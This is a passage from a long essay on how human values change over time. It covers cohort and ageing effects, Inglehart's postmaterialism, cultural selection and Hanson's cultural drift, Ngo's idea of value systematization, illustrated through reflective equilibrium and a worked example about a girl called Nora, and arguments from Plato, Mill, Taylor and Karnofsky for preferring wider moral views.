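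The panel studies make it less likely that ageing and current events cancel each other out for most opinions, since it would take a coincidence for them to do so on question after question. This is a judgement of plausibility, though, and it is weakest where we have independent reason to expect ageing to matter, as with the rise of conservation values.

### Security in youth

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered the best-known explanation of why cohorts differ. He argued that people most value whatever is scarce, so those who are poor or in danger care most about physical and economic safety. He also argued that people's priorities largely form before adulthood and then persist. A generation raised in peace and plenty should therefore care more than its parents about self-expression and having a say, and should continue to in harder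 times. Prosperity would then change a society's values only after a delay of decades.

To test this, Inglehart asked people which two of four national goals mattered most to them: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two materialists and those who chose the last two postmaterialists. In six West European countries around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one overall and by more than ten to one among people over 65, while the youngest adults were almost evenly split. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), he reported that the cohorts had not become more materialist as they aged, except temporarily when inflation was high, which suggests that the gap between young and old was not just an effect of age. By 2006, the two groups were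 about equal in size across the six countries.

The World Values Survey, which Inglehart helped to found, extended the comparison beyond Europe. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and Wayne Baker used data from 65 societies and found that economic development was associated with more secular outlooks and more emphasis on self-expression. But the values of historically Protestant, Orthodox, Islamic and Confucian societies still differed at similar levels of income. Rising wealth seemed to move their values in roughly the same direction from different starting points.

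Critics have mostly attacked the measure. "Fighting rising prices" is a sensible goal when prices are rising, whatever a person's deeper priorities. Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues, in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change* (1999), replaced that item with one about unemployment for some respondents in Canada and Germany, and the number who counted as postmaterialists changed a good deal. So when unemployment replaces inflation as the main economic problem, the original index can show a shift towards postmaterialism among people who are just as worried about money as before. Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor, in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition* (1993), challenged the theory itself, finding that education and the state of the economy at the time of the survey explained people's answers better than conditions in their youth did.

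Young people's values have also not always moved in the expected direction. The European Values Study has surveyed about 1,500 people per country every nine years since 1981. In an interview for Univers' *Atlas of European Values*, two of its researchers, Tim Reeskens and Inge Sieben, say that people's answers mostly stay the same throughout life and that the largest differences are between generations, as Inglehart would have expected. But in the 2008 and 2017 rounds, the youngest generations were slightly less progressive and slightly more authoritarian. Dutch people in their twenties and thirties, for example, judged abortion, divorce and euthanasia less favourably than baby boomers did, and were more open to a strong leader who could ignore parliament.

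This counts against the idea that each generation will be more liberal than the last, but perhaps not against Inglehart's mechanism. Reeskens suspects that worries about jobs and housing caused the shift, which would be the scarcity idea working in reverse. Sieben suggests instead that the boomers built an identity by resisting a powerful church, whereas young people now have nothing similar to resist. Cheaper housing would make the next cohort more liberal if Reeskens is right, but would have little effect if Sieben is.

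Inglehart's theory also can't fully explain fast changes by itself, such as the change in attitudes to same-sex marriage. *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart, 2017) proposes that generational replacement slowly builds support for a new norm until it seems to be the majority view. The social pressure to conform, which had held the change back, then speeds it up. That would explain why older Americans' views changed too, though some of them may have changed what they say in public more than what they value.

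### Arguments that appeal to everyone

Security in youth might explain a general loosening of attitudes, but it doesn't explain why opinion moved so much faster on some issues than on others. In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), Strimling, Vartanova, Jansson and Eriksson looked for the answer in the arguments available to each side. They started from the finding in moral psychology that liberals and conservatives both think it matters whether an act harms someone or treats them unfairly. Conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity, which liberals tend to discount.

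In their model, people hear arguments for and against a position and sometimes switch sides when an argument appeals to a concern they hold. An argument from purity can persuade only conservatives, while an argument from fairness can persuade anyone. So a position with more harm and fairness arguments in its favor than its rival will be more popular among liberals at first, and will gain support over time among both liberals and conservatives. The larger its advantage in these arguments, the faster its support should grow.

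To test this, the researchers asked people which kinds of argument apply to each side of 74 moral issues, and compared the results with 44 years of American polling. A position's advantage over the opposing one in harm and fairness arguments predicted whether liberals favoured it, whether it spread, and how quickly. Same-sex marriage is a clear example, because its opponents relied heavily on arguments about tradition and purity. Abortion is different because both sides can appeal to harm.

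The evidence is a correlation, and the ratings came at the end of the period, after campaigners had spent decades presenting gay rights as a matter of fairness. If people in 1975 would have struggled to name a fairness argument for same-sex marriage, the position's success may partly explain the arguments people now connect with it.

Arguments could drive public opinion even though adults rarely change their minds. A trend of a quarter of a percentage point a year requires a net gain of only one adult in a hundred every four years, which is about as much lasting change as Kiley and Vaisey found on typical questions. Arguments may also mostly influence teenagers who have no settled view yet, in which case the effect would appear in the data as cohort replacement.

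In many of the cases this theory explains, though, people are applying an old value, such as fairness, to a new case, such as gay couples, without changing their values. Inglehart's theory is about real changes in priorities, and both theories can be true.

### Imitation and selection

Customs can also spread without anyone being persuaded, because people copy those around them or because some groups grow while others fail. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea studied Brazil, where the Globo network reached different areas in different years. Its soap operas showed mostly small families. After the signal arrived, women in the area had fewer children, an effect about as large as that of 1.6 more years of schooling. Parents also began naming children after the characters. Because the signal arrived at different times, the study is better evidence of causation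 than most studies of culture. But it measured births rather than values, and viewers may have learned that a small family was possible without coming to want different things.

Biologists' tools can help to separate these processes. *A Computational Model for Measuring Adaptability Among U.S. Farmers* (2026) distinguishes cultural selection, in which some traits reproduce more successfully than others, from cultural drift, in which traits become more or less common by chance. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) uses an equation by George Price that splits the change in an average trait z into two terms:

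Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here w is relative success at being copied or leaving descendants, with an average of 1. The first term, selection, is positive when carriers with more of the trait tend to be more successful. The second, transmission, is the change in the trait as it is passed on. This is much like the cohort split, where one part comes from changing shares and the other from change within cohorts.

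The selection term can be divided again, into selection between groups and selection between individuals within a group. For example, two villages might start at equal size, with 80 percent of households sharing grain in a bad year in one and 20 percent in the other. The first village grows by a fifth while the second shrinks by a fifth, which raises the overall rate of sharing from 50 to 56 percent. Inside each village, however, households that keep their grain do better and their neighbours copy them, so the rate falls by 4 points in both. The overall rate still rises to 52 percent, but only because the difference in growth between the villages outweighs the copying inside them.

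In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often whole groups broke up or died out. They found that this happened often enough for selection between groups to work, but calculated that a single useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. This kind of selection is therefore too slow to explain the changes of the past century, although it may have shaped the traditions those changes replaced.

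### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the weakness of this kind of selection today is a serious danger. He came to the subject through falling birth rates, which he traced to half a dozen cultural trends, and then wondered why those trends all pushed in the same direction. He gives the fullest version of his argument in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, a conversation with the podcaster Ivan.

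Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cultures thrive in one region of this space and shrink or die outside it. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and the cultures drift too. Cultures as a group can keep up with the region only if there are many of them and those that leave it fail quickly, making room for the others. Hanson believes that all the conditions for this have worsened since 1700.

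| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred nations, with one elite culture across most of them |
| Cost of a harmful custom | Famine, defeat or absorption by neighbours | Mainly low fertility, which acts over centuries |
| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
| Attitude to changing the culture | Keep to custom | Since about 1900, elites and youth movements seek change |

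He accepts that many things still evolve well. Firms can try out different products or management styles, and the bad ones go bankrupt. He worries about matters on which people insist that everyone do the same, such as law and morality. For instance, almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, so hardly any evidence can accumulate about what happens when it is allowed.

Hanson thinks the causes youth movements champion have little to do with what helps a culture last, so he doubts that these movements have helped cultures keep up with a faster world. *Our Slapdash Cultural Change* adds that a change has usually spread everywhere before anyone can see its effects, and that no institution exists to study the failures. This is still his main theme. In autumn 2026, Hanson (2026) titled one post *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, and warned in another that civilizations may go on rising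 and falling unless we find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation".

Hanson calls these changes "drift" because their direction is close to random as far as survival is concerned. His use of the word differs from both the biologists' chance process and value drift as defined here, since reformers chose and endorsed many of the changes. Ivan finds the word odd for this reason and thinks the loss of variety matters more.

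Hanson expects the population to shrink but not die out. The economy and innovation would then decline, followed by the liberal habits that innovation had made worth copying. High-fertility groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would take over, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. He notes that the Amish, who now number 400,000, have doubled about every 20 years for more than a century, and says that a couple more centuries would make them dominant. At that rate they would number about 400 million in 200 years and would need nearly 290 years to reach today's world population. The projection also assumes that their children will continue to stay in the community and have large families when they can no longer live as a small minority inside a rich country.

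Other parts of the argument are also open to question. Hanson holds that selection between cultures matters more than improvement within them, and cites the success of species from fragmented habitats and of industries with many small firms. When Ivan asks how much more, Hanson calls the difference substantial but gives no figure. His count of cultures for 1700 is generous, because villages that shared a church, a language and a landlord did not have independent cultures. If the New Guinea estimates are any guide, selection among those villages was also slow.

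Selection can also act on customs without killing the people who hold them. Governments copy prosperous neighbours and abandon failed policies, sometimes within a decade. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper mainly about the risks of AI, agrees with Hanson that competition between communities has removed some of the most harmful customs, but adds that people can reflect on their culture and steer it through schools, criticism and debate. Hanson would answer that reflection works badly when the results take fifty years to appear. Birth rates are a good example of this, but they are nearly his only worked example, and it is not clear that the results of other modern changes in values are so delayed.

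A more basic objection is that a culture can be "adaptive" in this sense, meaning good at lasting and multiplying, and still be cruel. Hanson does not deny this. He says he values open inquiry, which neither the Amish nor the Haredim prize, and that people who want such a value to survive will have to combine it with habits that let a culture last. This is advice on how to preserve a value, and it leaves open whether the modern changes were improvements.

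### Are countries becoming more alike?

*Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, provides data to compare with Hanson's claim about lost variety. It analysed answers to 40 World Values Survey questions about values from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Overall, the differences between countries grew. They grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

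Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the four decades, but geographic proximity became a stronger predictor of similarity over time. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that values have diverged globally while converging within regions.

Countries can diverge even when their values move in the same direction. If acceptance of divorce rises from 40 to 80 percent in one country and from 20 to 30 percent in another, the gap grows from 20 points to 50. Inglehart could explain that pattern, since a country that grew secure later would have fewer cohorts raised in security. He would find it harder to explain a region that grows rich for two generations and still does not follow the West on self-expression.

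More recent work also suggests that cultural variety lasts. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, compared folklore, music, and the spread of norms and attitudes across ethnic groups. They found that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are still more culturally diverse today, even though a common environment and shared norms have made their members more alike. They did not measure change over recent decades, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the widening that Jackson and Medvedev found.

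These findings count against a single world culture among ordinary people. Hanson could reply that 76 countries are far fewer than hundreds of thousands of villages, and that convergence within regions leaves even fewer separate experiments. His claim about a shared culture among elites is harder to assess, because national surveys include few members of any elite and rarely report their answers separately.

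## How separate values are drawn into general principles

When people apply an old value such as fairness to a new case, they sometimes change their values, because they look for a principle that covers all the cases and then give up earlier judgements that don't fit it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this process in *Value systematization* (2023), where he defines it as learning to see one's earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He wrote mainly to explain how AI systems might acquire unintended goals, but he begins with people. His clearest example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare.

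Ngo compares this to the way physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, while people changing their values weigh simplicity against keeping the values they already have, which Ngo calls conservatism. He calls simplicity and conservatism meta-values because they are values about how one's other values should change.

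### From friends and rabbits to suffering

Suppose a girl called Nora will not hurt her friends, and will not hurt animals she knows, such as her dog and the neighbour's goat. She has never connected the two values. Then her friend Tom stops feeding his rabbit properly and begs her not to tell anyone. Telling would hurt Tom, but keeping quiet would leave the rabbit, which she also knows, hungry. The same week she sees a lorry full of pigs on its way to slaughter. The sight bothers her, although neither of her values applies to pigs she has never met.

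Nora asks herself what Tom, the rabbit and the pigs have in common, and decides that they can all suffer. She concludes that hurting them is wrong because suffering is bad, whoever suffers. Her two old values now look like special cases of this principle. The principle also helps her decide about the rabbit, whose hunger is worse than Tom's embarrassment, and it applies to the pigs.

Nora then has to revise any judgement that does not fit. She used to think it obvious that if she could spare either a friend or a stranger the same pain, she should help the friend. But if suffering is all that matters, the two pains are equally bad and she has no reason to prefer the friend, so she gives up the judgement that friends come first. This changes her values rather than just applying the old ones in a new way, because the earlier Nora could have known every fact about pain and still put a friend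 before a stranger.

Nora could have drawn a different principle from her old values. Friends and familiar animals also trust her, so "never hurt those who trust you" would have covered both just as well. That principle doesn't apply to the pigs, and it is compatible with putting friends first. Two girls with the same starting values could therefore end up with very different ones, which is one reason to doubt that reflection has a single endpoint.

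### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers do something similar on purpose, using a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she adjusts one or the other, and continues until they fit. In the narrow version she only makes her initial judgements consistent. In the wide version she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as biologists' theories about pain in fish.

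Judgements can win in this process as well as lose. Nora could decide that any principle that puts Tom on a level with a stranger must be wrong. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of such choices. It gives a score, Z, to each combination of judgements and principles:

Z = (α₁ × account) + (α₂ × systematicity) + (α₃ × faithfulness)

Account is how well the principles' implications match the person's current judgements. Systematicity is higher when there are fewer principles and they have more implications. Faithfulness is higher when the person keeps more of her original judgements, and adding new ones, such as a judgement about pigs, does not lower it. The weights on these three measures, α₁, α₂ and α₃, add up to 1. A computer picks the best principles for the current judgements, then the best judgements for those principles, and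 repeats this until neither changes.

A simplified version shows what is at stake for Nora. Let systematicity be 1 divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness the share of original judgements she keeps. She starts with five judgements: four about particular friends and animals she must not hurt, and one that friends come before strangers. She can keep all five if she adopts two principles, that suffering is bad and that friends come first. Or she can drop the fifth judgement and adopt only the principle about suffering. Either way her principles match the judgements she is left with, so account is 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the scores are:

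Keep: (0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.90

Drop: (0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.94

Nora drops the judgement. But if the weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, keeping it scores 0.95 and dropping it scores 0.92, so she keeps it. Whether friends still come first depends on how much Nora cares about simplicity, which the model does not specify.

Rawls accepted revisions like Nora's. In a passage that *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes, he says that a person may revise her judgements to suit an appealing theory that does not match them exactly. He went further in the original edition of his book, writing that "moral philosophy is Socratic" and that once we see the principles behind our judgements, we may want to change the judgements even if the principles fit them perfectly. Eggleston (2010) notes in *Practical Equilibrium* that this remark appears only in that edition.

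A judgement may need revising even when it already fits a principle. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao discusses an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A slaveholder might find that a principle based on skin colour matches all his intuitions about when a gentleman must help the victim of a whipping. The perfect fit should make him distrust the intuitions. Nora may likewise notice that "protect the animals you have met" matches everything she used to think about animals, but be unable to see why having met a pig should matter.

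There is some evidence that people change their minds in roughly this way. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) surveyed 137 Princeton students at the start and end of a moral philosophy course, along with 62 students who did not take it. On 12 controversies, such as eating meat and euthanasia, the philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more than the other students' on a seven-point scale. Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but did not change their views more. Perhaps the course worked mainly by making students doubt their first reactions, as Rawls's remark would suggest. But the link with intuition was small, the students had chosen their own courses, and we don't know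 whether their new views were more systematic than the old ones.

### Why not follow the stronger feeling?

In the discussion below Ngo's essay, Wei Dai, who had written about "moral simplification" years earlier, asked why a mind would want to draw its values into general principles. When two values conflict, people often follow whichever feels stronger at the time. Another commenter argued that if Nora cares about her friends and her animals for their own sake, a formula that covers both is only a shortcut. She might use it in a hurry, but she would keep checking it against the things she cares about. For the formula to replace them, her desire for simplicity would have to be stronger than the values it simplifies, and a desire that strong might leave her with no values, since an empty set is the simplest.

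Ngo answers that separate values are often too vague to follow. Nora's old rule doesn't settle whether a goat she has fed twice through a fence is an animal she knows, or how to weigh a rabbit's hunger against a friend's shame. He expects capable minds to notice and repair such gaps. Following the stronger feeling would always produce a decision, but not a stable one. Zhao mentions that people tend to call a policy safe when told it has a 90 percent chance of success, and call the same policy risky when told it has a 10 percent chance of failure.

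This is a good reason to want some rule for hard cases, but the rule need not be broad. Nora could decide that a pet's hunger outweighs a friend's embarrassment, and add further exceptions as cases come up. One commenter compared this to how chess players learn more and more exceptions to the maxims they started with. Nora's values would then be better defined but more complicated, which is the opposite of systematization.

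Dai suggested several other answers. One is that people want to reason explicitly about their values, which requires putting them into words, and they can only handle a fairly short list. That seems right for a committee drafting a policy. But as Zhao points out, people make most everyday moral judgements quickly and without any system, while a simple principle can be very hard to apply. Nora would have to estimate the suffering of everyone her choice affects to follow hers strictly. The limits of explicit reasoning also explain why she would write a summary of her values, but not why she would obey the summary when it conflicts with them.

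People may also systematize their values to gain status. Moral philosophers may win esteem for theories that are simple and fit many intuitions, and other people may gain from professing values that their community can easily recognize. This could explain why, as Ngo observes, people systematize their morals far more than their taste in food, which they don't have to defend. But status explains what people profess better than what they privately care about. The theory also predicts little until we know what a group admires, since a group could admire loyalty or subtlety as easily as simplicity.

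Dai also suggests that we apply to values a habit that works well for beliefs. If someone's guesses about the relative sizes of shapes nearly all agree with the formula for area, it is sensible to treat the few that don't as mistakes. The same reasoning works for values only if there are facts that make them right or wrong. Zhao argues that moral realists can defend a taste for simple theories on these grounds but that anti-realists may have no good defence of it, so whether Nora *should* prefer the broader principle is a separate question. People can also get plain facts wrong through this habit. Lerner and Leslie (2013) cite evidence that people often accept the statement "all ducks lay eggs", although male ducks lay none, and use it to argue against favouring general principles over judgements about cases.

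The most plausible explanation combines these answers. Conflicts and vague cases give people a reason to rework their values, and their habit of looking for simple explanations and need to justify themselves to others make a broad principle attractive. If so, people should differ a good deal in how far they generalize their values, and Ngo thinks they do, even at similar levels of intelligence. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, take the method's popularity as a sign that its main idea suits the inclinations of many philosophers, who may not be typical of people in general.

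### Do incoherent values change more?

If conflict between values pushes people to revise them, people with less coherent values should revise them more. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 13 longitudinal samples from seven cultures. The 7,126 participants were aged 5 to 18 at the start and reported their values two to six times.

The study used Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values. For each sample, a computer placed the ten values and all the children on a flat map, with each child as close as possible to the values she ranked high. A child who prizes achievement but cares little for power, which is next to it on the circle, does not fit well anywhere on such a map. The coefficient K measures the mismatch between a child's actual priorities and those her position implies. The researchers calculated K twice, once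 using a map drawn from the sample's own answers and once using a map fixed to Schwartz's circle.

They then compared K at the start with how much each child's values changed later. Of 88 correlations, 80 were positive and statistically significant. The pooled correlations were between 0.29 and 0.40 for the samples' own maps, and between 0.15 and 0.20 for Schwartz's circle. Incoherence therefore accounted for between 2 and 16 percent of the variation in how much children's values changed. The link was about as strong in young children as in adolescents.

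Careless answers could produce part of this result. A child who ticks boxes at random will give answers that fit the map badly and differ the next time, so her values will seem both incoherent and changeable. Daniel and colleagues also say they cannot identify a mechanism from their data. Children may feel a tension between their values and try to relieve it, or they may gradually absorb a more coherent set of values from the people around them.

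Even if tension does drive the change, children might relieve it by caring less about one of the conflicting values, without finding any principle. The measure would also have missed the change in Nora's values. Her care for her friends counts as benevolence and her concern with all suffering as universalism. These are next to each other on the circle, so she could have scored as perfectly coherent before she thought about suffering in general.

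### What a principle can leave out

Systematization can destroy a value if the new principle captures only part of what people cared about in it. In Ngo's example, someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Nora's friendship with Tom could change in the same way. Tom could reasonably feel that he had lost a friend if Nora still visited him in hospital, but only because she is good at cheering him up, and would visit a stranger instead if that did slightly more good.

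Values that don't fit the principle at all are at even greater risk. Suppose Nora promised her dying grandmother that she would look after a grave, and nobody will suffer if she stops. The promise used to be one of a dozen unconnected values. Once a concern with suffering covers the others, only the promise still needs its own rule, and dropping it would make her values much simpler. Ngo describes how, after most of an agent's values merge into one, any that is left over looks disproportionately complicated. He also thinks that many Westerners now treat loyalty, authority and purity as mere means to preventing harm, and that this is why they are less likely than others to condemn acts such as consensual cannibalism.

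The philosopher W. D. Ross, whom Eggleston quotes, thought it absurd to give up a moral conviction because it conflicts with a theory. He compared this to rejecting an actual experience of beauty because, under some theory, only certain things can be beautiful. Zhao adds that most people still distinguish between friends and strangers after reflection, and don't think the distinction needs a deeper justification. People who systematize their values also have to stop explaining somewhere. Nora can't derive the badness of suffering from anything more basic, so she can't easily object that loyalty to Tom has no further basis.

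As a compromise, Eggleston proposes that a moral theory can be in harmony with an intuition that contradicts it, as long as the theory implies that it is good for people to have that intuition. People who are devoted to their friends may well prevent more suffering than people who try to weigh everyone equally, so keeping her old feeling about Tom could be consistent with Nora's new principle. But she would then be keeping the feeling for its results, and she would have a reason to get rid of it if it stopped producing them.

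Some commenters on Ngo's essay doubt that the old values disappear. They think a written principle only describes a person's values, and that she will feel bad when she follows it against them. That discomfort matters in reflective equilibrium, because a judgement can count against a principle only if somebody still holds it. If Nora still feels uneasy about the neglected grave, she has a reason to reconsider her principle, but without that unease she may never notice that the principle left anything out.

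## Why prefer a wider view to a narrow one that is right today

A principle can leave out something that mattered in the values it replaced, so there should be something to gain from adopting it. The gain is obvious if the old values often gave wrong answers, but much less so if a person's narrow values give the right answer to everything she currently has to decide.

Ruth never opens a letter addressed to someone else, and she cares about this for its own sake. Her brother Paul thinks people should be able to decide who learns private things about them. His view is wider because it covers more cases and explains why Ruth's rule works, since a sealed envelope usually means that the sender wants only one person to read what is inside. As long as the family writes letters, Ruth and Paul behave almost identically. But when a cousin leaves her email open on the family computer, Ruth's rule doesn't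 cover it.

### Power, clarity and two senses of "right"

Paul's view has power, meaning that it covers many cases, and clarity, meaning that it makes his reasons visible. Either virtue can exist without the other. An experienced family judge may decide all sorts of unfamiliar cases well but be unable to explain how, in which case she has power but lacks clarity. A beach sign that reads "No swimming: strong current" gives a clear reason but is no use on any other beach.

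"Right today" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a view gives the right verdicts on present cases, or only that it is right by present standards. If everyone in a village once agreed that a husband may read his wife's letters, a husband who did so was right by the village's standards, but he may still have wronged his wife.

The arguments for a wider view depend on whether Ruth's verdicts are really right or right only by present standards. If they are really right, Paul can offer her only better answers in future, or a better understanding of why her present answers are right. Otherwise, she may already be making mistakes that neither she nor her neighbours can see.

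### The road to Larisa

The oldest argument comes from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates observes that a man who knows the way to Larisa and a man who only has a correct opinion about it will guide travellers equally well. Meno asks why anyone should then value knowledge more. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor, which ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions do good while they stay, but they "run away out of the human soul" (in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation) until their owner works out why they are true.

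A guide who has only a correct opinion about the road to Larisa might turn back if it bends in what looks like the wrong direction, while one who has made the journey knows about the bend. In the same way, a friend could point out to Ruth that steaming open one dull letter and resealing it would hurt nobody. Ruth couldn't answer this from her rule, but Paul could reply that the letter's owner would still lose her say over who reads it, however dull it is.

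But Plato's claim is doubtful as psychology. Adults' answers to survey questions mostly return to a stable baseline, even on subjects they have hardly thought about. Habit, pride and like-minded friends can keep an opinion in place as firmly as a reason can. Thinking can also make opinions less stable, as it may have done for the Princeton philosophy students. And people often have elaborate reasons for false opinions, which makes those opinions last just as well as true ones.

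A more defensible claim is that someone who knows why her view is true can tell which objections should change her mind. If Ruth understood why letters are private, she could leave her neighbour's letters sealed when she was merely curious, but open one from the hospital if he collapsed and it might say which drug he was taking. She would differ from a stubborn person, who would open neither, and from an impressionable person, who would open both.

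Plato also has Socrates say that statesmen such as Themistocles, who guided Athens well by right opinion alone, could not make others like themselves. Ruth can teach her children not to open letters, but preparing them for the cousin's email would be harder. Still, all of this supports clarity rather than breadth, because a guide can know the way to Larisa perfectly without knowing any other road in Thessaly.

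### Judges who have tried both

John Stuart Mill made an argument in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that favours breadth, although he used it to compare pleasures. He considered one pleasure better in kind than another if nearly everyone who knows both well prefers it, even when it brings more discontent. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. If the fool disagrees, Mill argued, it is because he knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both.

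The argument is easy to apply to outlooks. Paul once lived by Ruth's rule, remembers why it seemed enough, and would not go back to it. Ruth has never tried his view, so his testimony seems to count for more than hers.

People who leave a strict religious community for a big city often say they could never return, but so do people who have moved the other way. Mill addressed a similar problem when he argued that people who abandon the higher pleasures after knowing them have lost the capacity to enjoy them. But people who adopt a wider view can lose a capacity too. After twenty years of weighing everyone's interests equally, a woman may not remember what it was like to put her family first without question, which would make her a poor judge of that way of living.

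Even a unanimous panel would only tell us what people prefer. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1989) calls Mill's appeal to competent judges incoherent. Taylor distinguishes goals that have no claim on us once we stop wanting them, such as a strawberry ice cream after lunch, from goals that it would be insensitive or brutish to stop wanting. Moral goals are the second kind, and the fact that people always want something doesn't show that it is a moral goal. A hopelessly addicted smoker can't help wanting cigarettes, but that doesn't mean he ought to smoke. The testimony of people who have tried both views is useful mainly as a sign that they learned something in moving from one to the other, and we still have to find out what.

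### Which view can explain the other?

Taylor proposes examining the move between two outlooks and asking whether it was a gain in understanding. He takes the idea from Alasdair MacIntyre, whose 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* begins with everyday shocks, such as a man's employers suddenly firing him when he believed they valued him highly. As Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, MacIntyre thinks the man needs to learn that he was wrong and also to find a new story that shows how he could sensibly have believed what he did and how it misled him so badly. Likewise, a tradition of thought in crisis has to solve the problem that caused the crisis, explain why its earlier beliefs were open to that failure, and fit the solution and the explanation into its larger account of things.

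The model for this argument comes from physics. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked for whatever keeps pushing a cannonball after it leaves the cannon. Galileo and his successors treated some kinds of steady motion as needing no explanation. This solved the problem and also showed why the Aristotelians had been stuck, since the cause they were looking for did not exist. Nobody could tell an equally plausible story in which moving from Galileo back to Aristotle is a gain in understanding. Taylor thinks this asymmetry shows which view is better.

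Defenders of the older science may not have noticed any failure in it. It aimed to reveal a meaningful order in nature and our place in it, so they did not count better machines in a theory's favour. But everyone has some practical knowledge of how to get things done, and the older thinkers assumed that such knowledge would never achieve much. They could not explain why the new science was so good at getting things done.

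Sometimes moving to a wider view plainly corrects a mistake. In Taylor's example, Joe isn't sure that he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can do both. When he realizes that people can, he is confident that he loves her, because he knows which confusion he has cleared up. In an interview with Bohmann and Montero (2014), Taylor says that we often can't separate what we now understand from the error we corrected to reach it. If he is right, someone who grew up with a wider view may understand it less well than someone who had to give up a narrow one.

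Taylor's main moral example is cruelty. In the mid-eighteenth century, crowds watched executioners torture a parricide to death. Taylor thinks the spectators cared about pain, but also believed that a terrible crime disturbed an order running through society and the cosmos, and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. For people who no longer believe in that order, nothing outweighs the old concern about pain.

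This is convincing. But by the test given earlier, much of what changed was a factual belief, and the spectators could have explained a modern humanitarian as someone blind to the cosmic order. Taylor accepts that the verdict depends on whether people had good reason to abandon the old cosmology. His method therefore works best when a moral disagreement rests partly on a factual one. He makes the same point about the status of women, where opponents of equality relied on claims about women's abilities that experience refuted. He grants that some disputes, especially between very different cultures, may have no rational solution.

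When there is no fact to check, each side can often explain the other away. A Freudian may explain a believer's faith as a wish for a protective father, and the believer may explain the Freudian's disbelief as pride. We should therefore ask someone with a wider view to do more than explain why the narrow one is mistaken. They should be able to predict where it will succeed and fail, in terms that its holder can check. Paul can predict that Ruth's rule will serve her well with sealed envelopes and badly with open email accounts, and she will be able to see for herself that he was right.

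Several critics object that MacIntyre's theory depends on the standards of his own tradition and so doesn't escape relativism. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel, 2015) argues that they are mistaken. The objection is weakest in cases like the cannonball, where the losing side already knew it had a problem. But people inside a tradition can misjudge their own progress. In MacIntyre's history of Catholic philosophy, as Lutz retells it, leading thinkers after Aquinas damaged the tradition with changes they took to be improvements.

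Taylor claims only that one view can be "less false" than another, and a third may later prove better than both. He admits that people who come to see their own culture as one among many may be unhappier, and may lose something valuable that only an unreflecting life provides. He still thinks they understand the human condition more truly. A person could agree with him about that and still prefer an unreflecting life.

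### Ethics for people who will know better

In *Future-proof ethics*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worries about views that are right only by present standards. He points out that people who trusted the common sense of their time have approved of slavery, wife-beating and lynching. Anyone who relies on intuitions absorbed from their neighbours runs the same risk. He wants a way of making decisions that later generations, or a better-informed version of himself, would still think good after a great deal of moral progress.

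He proposes to derive his moral judgments from a few principles. One is to compare all benefits and harms on a consistent scale, so that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Another is to count the interests of everything that can feel pleasure and suffering, including animals and perhaps some AI systems. He relies on principles mainly because many things distort our intuitions, such as convenience, fashion and disgust at unfamiliar people. A person can check a handful of principles closely for these distortions, but not thousands of separate intuitions.

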